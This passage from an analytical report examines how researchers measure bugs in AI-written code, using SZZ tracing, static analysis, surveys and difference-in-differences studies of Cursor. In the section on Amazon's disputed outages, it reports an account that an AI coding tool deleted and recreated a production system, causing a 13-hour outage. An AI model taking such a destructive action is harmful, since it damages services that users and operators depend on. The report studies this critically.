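| Fixes just after an AI commit | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Ratio | – | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Over the whole history, the ratio is 17% divided by 30%, or 0.57. AI commits look much safer than human ones, even though they are equally safe, because most of the human fixes date from the early period, when there were no AI commits for them to follow. The ratio for the last 500 commits alone is 1, the correct value.

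Under these assumptions, the ratio for the whole history is (1 − AI share in the late period) ÷ (1 − AI share overall). If agents had written 400 of the last 500 commits, the ratio would be 0.33, the same as the published figure for Claude Code. If they had written only 50, it would be 0.95, and the choice of period would barely change it.

The second case may be closer to the average project. Across the projects in which Khosravani and Mockus found AI commits, agents wrote only 6.7% of commits in March 2026, not counting other bots. At that share, this bias could lower the ratio by 7% at most. It could explain the published ratios only if projects with very heavy agent use dominate the calculation.

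A second bias could be large even when the period is right. People often commit to the same file several times in a row, so a human fix is likely to follow another human commit. If people and agents never touched the same files, the ratio would be zero, however many bugs the agents had left in their own files. Counting only human fixes makes this worse, because a bug that Claude Code introduces and later fixes itself is never counted.

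Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest evidence among their measures of code quality. Their data are missing 15% to 46% of the more recent commits, so the commit that appears to come just before a fix often did not.

The file-level method agreed with ordinary line-level SZZ on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change in 99% of 357 pairs, each consisting of a human fix and a file. However, line-level SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the pairs (about four) to AI, so a method that labeled every pair "human" would also have agreed in 99% of cases.

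The file-level method attributed 2.0% of the pairs to AI, or about seven. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the method slightly overcounts AI commits and that line-level ratios would be even lower. That conclusion is based on a difference of about three pairs. Line-level ratios would have the same time-period problem, because they would still compare fixes from the whole history with the overall AI share of commits.

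## Running automated checks before and after each AI-written change

Static analysis can check a commit as soon as it exists, whereas tracing a bug fix to its source has to wait until somebody notices the bug and repairs it. For example, the Python checker Pylint has a rule for undefined names, so it can flag the missing constant in librealsense on the day Copilot commits the code that uses it. A checker also applies the same rules to every commit, regardless of who wrote it or how few people use the software.

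The main difficulty is that most codebases already trigger many warnings. A checker that runs only on the latest version will report problems people introduced over the years along with any that an agent added recently.

### Separating new warnings from old ones

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by checking each file that an AI-authored commit changed twice:

1. They retrieved the file as it stood in the parent commit, the version just before the change, and as the AI commit left it.
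2. They ran the same checkers on both versions. Pylint covered Python, ESLint covered JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep looked for insecure patterns in all three languages.
3. They matched the two sets of warnings. If the same rule gave the same message at the same or a nearby line, they treated it as one old warning, because new lines higher up push the rest of a file down.
4. They counted an unmatched warning in the new version as introduced only if it was on a line that the commit had changed. They counted an unmatched warning in the old version as fixed.

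Suppose an agent edits a file that calculates delivery charges. It adds three lines near the top, narrows an error handler, writes a line that uses an undefined name, and deletes the only call to a rounding library.

| Warning | Before | After | How the method counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable | Line 40 | Line 43 | Old warning that moved |
| Undefined name | None | Line 61, a new line | Introduced |
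| Handler catches every error | Line 90 | None | Fixed |
| Unused import | None | Line 2, unchanged | Not counted |

The agent caused the last warning, because nothing uses the rounding library any more, but the method ignores it because the import line predates the change. An unused import is harmless, but the same rule would hide a serious mistake if an agent deleted a definition and left code elsewhere in the file that depends on it. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) describes a wider check, which runs the analysis program SonarQube on the repository before and after each of 1,210 pull requests by agents is merged. That should catch more of the damage outside the edited lines.

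The rule for counting fixes is looser than the rule for counting introductions. If a later AI commit uses the rounding library again, the unused-import warning disappears and the method counts it as fixed, although it never counted the warning as introduced. This biases the comparison of introduced and fixed warnings in the tools' favour.

### What the checks found

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 302,579 commits in 6,299 public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. They covered Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, and left out test files.

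| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Commits that introduced one | Share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | 8.5% |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | 0.5% |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 | 9.1% |

The 9.1% mostly reflects untidy code. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a correctness issue, the type closest to an ordinary bug. Warnings cluster heavily within commits, so these few commits introduced all 28,931 correctness issues.

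More than four fifths of the correctness issues were undefined names. One was in firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting data from websites. In a commit described in its message as a fix, Devin passed on a value called "cache" that the function had never defined, so any call that reached that line would crash.

Some smells can also be considered bugs, though. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches too much. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a handler that ignored every error while loading a file. If the file is damaged, the program carries on without the data and doesn't report the problem, which a user who lost data that way would call a bug.

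AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they introduced. That surplus is only 1.6% of the number introduced, so the looser rule for fixes could easily account for it. However, AI commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, including about 1.5 times as many security issues. This second result is more convincing because the method is biased towards counting fixes.

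Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them valid, meaning that the code does what the warning describes. An unused variable can be a valid issue without making the program misbehave, so this figure is not the share of warnings that are defects. Judging by the published figures, the method had marked 45 of the 99 issues as surviving in the latest version, about twice the share in the full data, so the sample may not be typical. Because the researchers looked only at issues that the checkers had reported, their review can't show how many faults the checkers missed.

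### What survival means

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. They counted an issue as surviving if the checkers, when run again, reported the same rule with similar code around it. Survival therefore shows that an issue was not removed, but not that it caused harm.

In Stirling-PDF, a document editing tool, Claude left an unused variable, and the maintainer removed it the next day in a commit titled "Fix TypeScript linting error". A crash that Devin introduced in firecrawl lasted 42 days. The unused variable was harmless but was fixed sooner, probably because a checker was already reporting it. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, added a web request with no time limit. That request is still in the code, and the missing limit matters only if the other server stops responding.

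An issue that disappears may already have done a lot of harm, as the one in firecrawl could have. It may also have disappeared for reasons other than a fix. If somebody deletes or entirely rewrites a file, all its issues count as resolved. Liu and colleagues also scanned every branch of each repository, including work that may never have reached the main version, so an issue on an abandoned branch would look fixed.

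The ages of the issues suggest that something like this happened often. The survival rate was 21.3% for AI issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers repaired issues gradually, the older ones should have survived less often, so most of the issues that disappear seem to do so early.

None of these figures can show that AI code is worse than human code, because they have no human group for comparison. An AI rate of 9.1% would be worse than the human rate if people introduce an issue in 5% of their commits, but better if they do so in 15%. Liu and colleagues left out a human group because some AI code goes unrecorded, but having no comparison is a bigger problem. Unrecorded AI code makes the two groups more alike, so it usually shrinks a difference between them and seldom creates one.

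### Adding a human group

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran Semgrep before and after agent and human commits in 182 open-source projects, from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line of source code as human commits (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.21). The ratio was 1.51 (1.33 to 1.70) for warnings that Semgrep rates as high severity. A second program, which checks a project's outside packages for known vulnerabilities, gave a ratio of 1.10.

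The comparison adjusts for differences between projects and for the number of lines changed, but not for the kind of work within a project. Code that handles passwords or database queries will trigger more security rules than code that formats dates, so the ratio depends partly on which kind of code developers give to agents.

Matching individual changes can reduce this problem. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied Terraform, a language for describing the servers and networks that a program needs. The researchers paired each agent pull request with the human one closest in time from the same repository, preferring one of similar size. In 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of agent pull requests and 10.3% of human ones introduced a problem. The odds ratio was 1.02 (0.83 to 1.25), so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

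Barrak and colleagues also took two precautions that are rare in this field. They searched individual commits for traces of agents, which moved many pull requests out of the human group, and two of the researchers checked samples of the findings without knowing whether an agent or a person had written the code. However, their six rules concern waste and poor organisation, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file, so the result provides little evidence about bugs. The same design would work with rules that detect bugs.

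Agents did better than people on a simpler check. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the lines that pull requests added for text patterns associated with eight kinds of security weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one pattern matched in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, so they had more opportunities to match a pattern. OpenAI's Codex supplied about 59% of the agent pull requests in this analysis, and its 2.5% rate lowers the combined figure.

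Kraishan didn't check the code as it was before each change, so old code moved to another file counts as new. Text patterns can also match harmless code. An early version of his pattern for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements, which inflated that category about 150-fold until he corrected it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, mostly from the first half of 2025, while Xia and Miller counted warnings per line over the following year, using a much larger set of rules. An agent could have fewer pull requests with warnings but more warnings per line if each of those pull requests contains more warnings.

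### CodeRabbit's 1.7 times

The most widely quoted comparison is *Our new report* (2025) by CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer. It covers 470 open-source pull requests, 320 of which showed signs of AI co-authorship. CodeRabbit assumed that people wrote the other 150 without AI. The report found 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of about 1.7.

An issue here is a reviewer's comment, not a confirmed defect. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* says that automated tooling reviewed the pull requests and that CodeRabbit sorted the findings using its own issue types. The tool was presumably CodeRabbit's own product. Developers may also have fixed many of the problems before merging the code, in which case those problems never reached users.

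The severity ratings are hard to take at face value. Help Net Security reports 240 critical and 257 major issues per 100 human pull requests, which would mean that the average human pull request contained more than two critical faults. AI pull requests had more findings of every severity, including 341 critical and 447 major issues per 100, but these two categories made up 73% of the AI findings and 77% of the human ones. The mix was therefore, if anything, slightly milder for AI, although CodeRabbit presents the figures as severity escalating with AI.

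CodeRabbit counted findings per pull request without adjusting for size, which could explain the whole gap. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from a competing vendor, reports 1.6 times as many findings in AI pull requests as in human ones, close to CodeRabbit's 1.7. But the AI pull requests in Kodus' data were 2.6 times as large, so they had about 0.6 times as many findings per line. CodeRabbit's post gives no sizes. If its AI pull requests were also 2.6 times as large, its ratio per line would be 0.65. The count per pull request still matters to a team that receives longer changes for the same work, because the team has more comments to deal with, but it doesn't show that AI writes worse code.

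An AI reviewer can also treat the two groups differently. If it can see that a commit message names Claude or Copilot, it may judge the code more strictly, as a person might. CodeRabbit's largest gap was in readability, where AI pull requests had more than three times as many issues, and readability is partly a matter of taste. The bias could also run the other way, because a reviewer built on a model similar to the one that wrote the code may make the same wrong assumption and miss the error. CodeRabbit could test for both biases by removing the signs of authorship and having people check a sample of comments from each group, as Barrak and colleagues did.

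CodeRabbit's statistics probably overstate its certainty as well. Knowles (2025), in *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*, reports that the company used Poisson rate ratios, which in their basic form assume that issues occur independently. If they did, with an average of 10.83 issues per pull request, about one pull request in ten would have more than 15. In CodeRabbit's data, the 90th percentile was 26. Issues evidently cluster, so the 470 pull requests contain less information than the calculation assumes. A few unusual cases could especially skew the results for the human group, which has only 150 pull requests.

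### How well warnings predict bugs

All of these comparisons matter for defects only to the extent that warnings go with defects, and the evidence for that is weak.

Most warnings about serious bugs turn out to be false alarms. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) reports that researchers labelled 364 warnings of memory errors in the Linux kernel and two other large C projects, and found that only 45 (12%) were real bugs. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, developers and reviewers found 105 real bugs among 433 warnings (24%), according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026). Both shares are far below the 85.9% validity that Liu and colleagues reported, mainly because these reviewers judged whether the code was actually faulty, which is a stricter test.

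Checkers also miss most bugs. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025), the best of five static analysis programs detected 31 of 112 known security bugs in C and C++ projects. Together the five produced 44,332 reports but gave no warning for most of the functions that contained a security bug.

Code with many warnings might still be worse code, even if the warnings don't point at the bugs. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2021), in *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, tested this on 23 Java projects, using 1,723 bugs for which at least three researchers had agreed on the lines that fixed them. They compared files in which somebody was about to introduce a bug with files involved in other changes. The first group had more warnings per line, but the difference was tiny. In a random pair with one file from each group, the file about to receive a bug has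 more warnings per line about 52.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Counting only the 49 of 314 rules that a popular build tool turns on by default raises this to 55%. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) also found a small effect, using a different checker.

Trautsch and colleagues found that warning density tended to rise with the bug-inducing change, which is the point a before-and-after check examines. They also cite work by Nagappan and Ball at Microsoft, in which warnings predicted which parts of a system would have the most defects. Warnings can therefore help a team decide where to look, and a carefully chosen set of rules works better than all the rules at once.

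In Trautsch and colleagues' data, files with new bugs at first seemed to have fewer warnings than the rest of the project. This was misleading because warning density falls over the years, so recently edited files have fewer warnings than old, unedited ones. A study that compared this year's AI commits with human code from five years ago could make AI look better for the same reason.

False alarms also make a ratio like Xia and Miller's hard to interpret. Suppose that 12 of every 100 warnings on human code are real bugs, as in the C projects, and that AI code of the same length produces 114 warnings. At least two explanations fit:

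| | Human code | AI code with more bugs | AI code with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| False alarms | 88 | 90 | 102 |
| All warnings | 100 | 114 | 114 |

If a checker gives twice as many warnings for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, the AI-written changes may contain twice as many of the bugs it can find, or the extra warnings may all be false alarms. Checking a random sample of warnings from each group by hand would distinguish these cases. The bugs that the checker misses could still differ between the groups, especially if agents run the same checker before they commit, because an agent can clear every warning and leave its other mistakes in place.

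Xia and Miller also followed each added line after the merge, which let them partly test their warnings against later events. Within 180 days, a bug-fixing commit had changed or removed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate was 51% higher for agents (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%). Their Semgrep results point in the same direction, but most of the SZZ comparisons favoured agents.

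Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a bug fix. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code's commit messages use bug-fix words more often than human ones do, which would make code seem to need more fixing where agents do most of the work. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines, but people made the rest, so the wording of agents' commit messages is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

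Kraishan's data allow a rougher test, because he also recorded how often developers reversed a merged pull request within 90 days. Claude Code had about twice the human rate of security patterns, yet developers reversed 10.5% of its pull requests, compared with 11.5% of human ones. Devin's code did not differ from human code in density of security patterns, but developers reversed 14.5% of its pull requests.

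## Defects that developers themselves blame on AI

A developer who fixes a bug often knows things about it that no checker or Git history can reveal. She may remember that she pasted the faulty function from ChatGPT, or that her prompt left out the requirement the function violates. Researchers can use her account to attribute a defect to AI even where the tool left no trace, and to explain why the defect happened. She has also judged that the code was wrong, which a static analysis warning doesn't establish.

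### A catalogue of 87 types

Tufano and colleagues used developers' own accounts to build a catalogue of problems in AI-generated code. They began with commit messages from public GitHub activity between January 2022 and October 2025. To match their search, a message had to contain four things close together:

- a corrective action, such as "fix"
- a problem, such as "bug" or "error"
- a phrase that assigns the cause, such as "introduced by"
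- the name of one of 17 AI tools

"Fixed bug introduced by Copilot" meets all four conditions. Two researchers independently read each of the 914 matches, and two others reviewed any disagreement. Most of the matches were false, so counting every match would have produced about three times as many AI bugs as the researchers confirmed.

They also collected 6,491 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, and analysed the 299 that contained code, had between 2 and 19 exchanges, and included an apology from the model or a phrase such as "You're right!" Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools. The commits yielded 51 types of issue, the conversations added 25 and the interviews 11, for a total of 87. That total depends on how finely the study divided the categories. Before discussing a commit, two of the people labelling it chose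 exactly the same labels only 40% of the time, though they agreed on the broad category 65% of the time.

One of the commits repairs a script that installs OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Copilot had updated the version number correctly but invented the checksum that the script uses to verify the download, so the script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it.

In another commit, a developer complains that Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason". Sorting a list is valid code, so a static checker would not flag it, and noticing the defect required knowing how the poll was supposed to look.

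The conversations include mistakes that developers caught before committing. One developer asked ChatGPT to extend an F# program, and the model dropped functions that it had written correctly a few messages earlier. The developer replied, "You left out all the Yield methods". If he corrected this before committing, the repository's history would not show it.

Conversations and interviews can also reveal why the tool went wrong. Where the reason was clear, Tufano and colleagues attributed 116 issues to the model, which had, for example, lost track of a long conversation or invented a function, and another 70 to the developer's prompt, which in 43 cases left out a requirement. All 20 interviewees admitted that their own prompts had caused some of their problems. A bug caused by a missing requirement can still be an effect of AI use, because a developer writing the function by hand might have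 remembered it.

The type of a defect seldom shows whether a person or an AI introduced it. Eight interviewees thought that many AI defects resemble human ones, although almost all of them also knew of some defects specific to AI.

### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

The catalogue can't be used to calculate a defect rate, because it doesn't count all the defects in a body of AI-assisted code or measure how much of that code there is. Its 230 confirmed commits come from nearly four years of public activity on GitHub, while Liu and colleagues found 1,650 AI-authored commits that introduced correctness issues in just 6,299 repositories. Most people who fix an AI bug evidently don't mention AI in the commit message. Those who do may be especially annoyed, or may have found a bug strange enough to remark on. Developers also can't blame AI for bugs they haven't found, and 19 of the 20 interviewees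 said that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot.

Even the ranking of defect types depends on where the researchers looked:

| | Commits | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Missed edge cases | 13 | 25 |
| Wrong algorithm or strategy | 7 | 54 |

Missed edge cases are nearly twice as common as wrong algorithms in the commits, but less than half as common in the conversations. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Neither column measures how often AI code has these faults.

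A catalogue of issue types can still be sound when so many cases are missing that a count would be unreliable. To test their apology filter, the researchers read 30 conversations without an apology and found real issues in two. At that rate, the filter could have excluded as many as 240 conversations with issues, compared with the 299 they analysed. But every issue in those two conversations belonged to a type already in the catalogue. New types also became rarer, falling from one per 6 commits in the first round to one per 36 in the last.

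The list may lack some failures of newer agents, because the commits end in October 2025 and all the conversations are with ChatGPT. A reviewer can use the list to decide what to check, such as any checksum or web address that the tool could not have known.

### WhatsApp's "equivalent bug rates"

A company that records which changes its AI tools make could calculate their bug rate, which public commit messages can't provide. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-house AI system at WhatsApp that produced more than 3,000 accepted code changes over 25 months. The paper reports "equivalent bug rates between AI-generated and human-written code". Staff nevertheless blamed a person's error on individual circumstances, but took an AI error as a failure of the whole approach.

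The paper makes the claim of equivalence in passing, while discussing attitudes to AI, and has no data to support it. It gives no bug counts for the two groups, no follow-up time and no method for tracing a bug to its author. It lists four kinds of failure from WhatsApp's incidents, including subtle logic errors and unintended side effects, but not how many of each there were. Mao and colleagues also work for Meta, WhatsApp's owner, and are describing their own system. The claim may be true, but the paper is weak evidence for it.

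Even equal bug rates wouldn't show that the AI wrote equally good code. The team chose tasks partly because AI could do them, which Mao and colleagues acknowledge may overstate its effectiveness. People also improved many changes before accepting them. In a project to replace an unsafe Erlang library, the system generated 632 changes. People accepted 252 unaltered, edited 312 and abandoned 68. Most of the edits were minor, such as changes to names or formatting, but the paper describes 52 of the abandoned changes as "beyond saving".

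The bias could also affect the bug rates. According to Mao and colleagues, it creates pressure to validate AI code more strictly. If reviewers respond by catching more of the AI's mistakes, equal bug rates after review imply that AI code had more bugs beforehand. However, some reviewers accepted AI changes as if they were harmless automatic edits. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing how many bugs reviewers caught.

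### How blame gets into incident reports

Suppose a team releases ten bugs in AI-assisted changes and ten in other changes, and writes a report on each. Eight of the reports on the first ten list "AI-assisted change" as a cause. The reports on the other ten list a tight deadline, a new employee or a missing test, but none lists "human-written code". A researcher who searches the reports for causes will find AI listed eight times and human authorship never, even though both groups had the same number of bugs.

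The reports could also undercount other causes. Tight deadlines and missing tests probably contributed to some of the bugs blamed on AI, but an investigator who already has a satisfying explanation may stop looking. The team would then underestimate how much improving its tests could help.

AI errors may warrant different treatment from human ones because thousands of developers use the same model, so a mistake it makes for one of them may recur for others, unlike a single engineer's slip. A team can check whether a mistake does recur by looking for it in other changes by the same tool.

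People can also have reasons to understate AI's role. A developer may not want to admit using a tool, and a company that sells AI tools would rather find another cause. A team could reduce bias in both directions by asking the same questions about every incident and having someone classify the causes from reports that don't reveal whether AI wrote the code.

### Four in five organisations

Surveys of managers gather such judgements on a larger scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reported for LeadDev that 81% of engineering leaders had experienced an incident in the previous six months. The figure comes from a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026). The respondents, surveyed in July and August 2026, were 300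 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases.

LeadDev's headline goes further than the finding it reports. The leaders said their organisation had had "a production incident or service outage linked to its use of AI-coding tools". An incident can be much smaller than an outage, and a link is not necessarily a cause. The wording also covers uses of the tools other than writing code, so an incident like Amazon's, in which an engineer followed a tool's bad advice, could count.

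A company also has to answer yes if AI played a part in just one of its incidents. If a company has *n* incidents in six months, and each has an independent probability *p* of a link to AI, then

probability of at least one linked incident = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A *p* of about 8% is enough to produce Undo's 81% if each company had 20 incidents, and about 3% is enough if each had 50. The survey could therefore have produced this result even if AI played no part in the great majority of incidents. If the leaders had answered the same question about human-written code, the figure would probably have been close to 100%.

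Senior leaders mostly learn about incidents from other people's reports, which may contain the biases described above. They also have reason to doubt some of the diagnoses, since 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. Undo sells root-cause analysis, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

Two other vendors have published similar surveys. Qodo, which sells AI code review, commissioned one from the firm Censuswide in March 2026. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems after release, presents one by Hanover Research in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026).

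| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders, US and UK | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI tools in six months |
| Qodo | 500 engineers and engineering leaders, US | 89% had at least one AI-related incident; one in four had a complete outage directly caused by AI code |
| New Relic | 200 technology decision-makers at US companies using AI in software engineering | 78% report more incidents when AI code ships |

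Qodo's two results show how much the wording matters. Among the same respondents, 89% reported an "AI-related" incident, while about 25% reported a complete outage "directly caused" by AI.

Most of New Relic's respondents also rated AI code above human code at review. AI code may look better than it is, but a more benign explanation for high ratings alongside more incidents is that a team releasing twice as many changes can have more incidents even if each change is safer.

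### Amazon's disputed outages

A detailed account of one incident can separate causes that a survey combines. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, had an outage in one region. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that an Amazon AI coding tool had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating the system. Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI".

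The two accounts disagree less about what happened than about what to call the cause. The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. Taken together, the accounts describe failures at several points:

| Point of failure | What the accounts say |
|---|---|
| The action | An AI tool deleted and recreated the system, according to the Financial Times |
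| Permissions | A misconfigured role allowed it, according to Amazon |
| Review | Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards, so it presumably had not been before |

If the newspaper's account is right, the outage required both the deletion and the faulty permissions, and a second person might have stopped it. Because deleting a system is an action rather than a faulty line of code, SZZ would have no line to trace, and static analysis of the service's code would have nothing to flag.

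Amazon argues that the same outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. That is a good reason to fix the permissions, but it doesn't show whether AI made the outage more likely. To judge that, we would need to know how often an engineer with the same access would have deleted the system. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is the relevant comparison, but its public statement on the outage gives no figures for it.

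The accounts of Amazon's shopping-site outages in March 2026 are harder to reconcile. One incident, the one with the outdated wiki, involved AI tools, but Amazon said its cause was "unrelated to AI". Business Insider, as quoted in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, reported that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor to an incident on 2 March. Customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. If only one of the March incidents involved AI, both accounts must be about the same incident.

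Another internal document, a briefing note quoted by the Financial Times in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the contributing factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites CNBC's report that a senior vice-president planned to add "controlled friction" to the most critical deployments. A researcher classifying the 2 March incident would record AI as a contributor if they used the internal review, but user error if they used the public statement.

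## Comparing projects that adopt AI tools with projects that do not

Researchers can also study how a whole project changes after it adopts an AI tool, without determining who or what caused each incident. They find the date each project started using the tool, then compare the change in its code with the change in similar projects that had not started using it. For this, they need to know one date per project instead of who or what wrote every line.

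Like churn figures, totals for a whole project include AI's indirect effects on human work, which studies of single commits miss. For example, AI can change how much a team builds, overload its reviewers, or free developers to fix old bugs.

### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a group of projects adopts an AI code editor, and a similar group does not. The average number of static analysis warnings per project changes as follows:

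| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 1,000 | 1,400 | × 1.40 |
| Non-adopters | 1,000 | 1,075 | × 1.075 |

Warnings rose by 40% in projects that adopted the editor and by 7.5% in projects that did not, so the editor's estimated effect is 1.40 / 1.075, or a rise of about 30%. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 40% to the editor. The method's name refers to subtraction because researchers often work with logarithms, which turn the division into 0.336 − 0.072 = 0.264. The groups don't have to start at the same level. If the non-adopters had gone from 200 warnings to 215, the estimate would be the same.

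The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the editor the adopters' warnings would also have risen by 7.5%. Nobody can observe whether that is true. If the adopters were about to begin a rewrite that would have raised their warnings by 20% anyway, the editor's real effect is an increase of about 17% (1.40 / 1.20). Researchers usually check whether warnings in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Similar trends make the assumption more believable, but they can't rule out a rewrite that began in the same month the projects adopted the editor.

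Projects adopt AI tools at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. A project that adopts in March can serve as a comparison for one that adopted the previous October, but only until March. The older standard method, two-way fixed effects, also uses projects that have already adopted as comparisons. If the tool is still increasing the October adopter's warnings in March, the March adopter's increase will look smaller than it is.

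He and colleagues avoided this in their study of Cursor by using an imputation estimator, which predicts what each adopter's figures would have been without the tool. They fitted the prediction only to months in which a project had not adopted Cursor:

Ŷᵢₜ(0) = μᵢ + λₜ + Γ′Zᵢₜ

Here Ŷᵢₜ(0) is the predicted outcome for project *i* in month *t*, such as the logarithm of its warnings. The term μᵢ is the project's own usual level, and λₜ is whatever moved all projects that month. Zᵢₜ is a list of traits that change over time (lines of code, age, contributors, new stars and new issues), and Γ gives the weight of each. They then compared the prediction with the actual outcome, Yᵢₜ:

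effect = average of (Yᵢₜ − Ŷᵢₜ(0)) over all months after adoption

For the adopters in the example, the prediction would be 1,075 warnings and the actual figure 1,400.

To make the parallel trends assumption more plausible, they also matched each adopter with similar projects. They estimated every candidate's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and activity, including its activity in each of the previous six months, because two projects that are equally active in one month may differ in whether their activity is rising or falling. For each adopter, they then picked three non-adopters with a similar probability and the same main programming language.

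### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

He et al. found 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, judging by configuration files, and matched them with 1,380 that had not. The main estimate uses 801 adopters and 1,172 controls. Warnings rose by 30.3%, and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41.6%.

Commits were 55% higher in the first month and 15% higher in the second. The gain then disappeared, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

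The share of duplicated lines rose by an estimated 7%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2% to +17%). This gives little support to GitClear's warnings about duplication but doesn't contradict them. The checker, SonarQube, usually counts a block as duplicated only if it has at least ten matching statements or 100 matching tokens, so it would miss many of the five-line copies that GitClear counts.

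A sample of the new warnings gives some idea of how many might be bugs:

| Type of warning | New per project per month, before Cursor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 |
| Code hygiene | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Error handling | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| API usage | 17.8 | 13.4 |

Naming, hygiene, style and complexity together made up about 60% of the net increase in warnings, and logic errors only about 2%. Security warnings doubled, though from a low level. These figures come from a convenience sample with no comparison group, so they can't establish that Cursor caused the changes. They suggest that a 30% rise in warnings is a poor measure of the rise in bugs.

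### Testing the 30%

A result in an appendix to the Cursor paper should lower confidence in the 30% figure. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna. Like the original method, it avoids using earlier adopters as comparisons, but it estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and adjusts only for traits that projects had before adoption. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

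| Outcome | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% (4 to 58) | +54% (14 to 108) |
| Warnings | +30% (18 to 44) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
| Complexity | +42% (27 to 57) | −4% (−23 to +20) |

He and colleagues suggest that the second method may be too imprecise to detect the effect, because many monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects. Imprecision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second method's interval for warnings ends at 14%, while the first method's starts at 18%, and the intervals for complexity don't overlap either.

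The methods also differ in how they treat traits that change after adoption, and He and colleagues say there is no consensus on when adjusting for these traits helps. All three methods show that projects added more code, but only two show more warnings. Two-way fixed effects, the older method, gives an 18% rise in warnings. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results.

#### Adjusting for code size

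Code size is especially difficult to adjust for because adoption changes it. Suppose Cursor helps a team grow a project from 10,000 lines to 20,000, and the project's warnings rise from 100 to 200. A model that ignores size will show a 100% increase, while one that compares the project with others of 20,000 lines will show none. The first figure is relevant to the people who maintain the project, and the second to anyone asking whether the new code is worse per line.

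In a separate model that controls for code size and the previous month's figures, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity still rose by 9%. They conclude that much of the rise in warnings comes from projects growing faster, so projects that use Cursor may produce no more warnings than other projects growing at the same pace.

However, they also list lines of code among the traits the main model adjusts for. If it does adjust for them, the 30% already allows for growth in size, at least roughly, and size alone can't explain why the two models disagree. The 9% and the 41.6% also aren't directly comparable, because the 9% excludes any increase carried over from the month before.

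#### Hidden AI use

Some projects counted as non-adopters probably use AI without leaving a trace of it. The Cursor study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever AI tools developers already had, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

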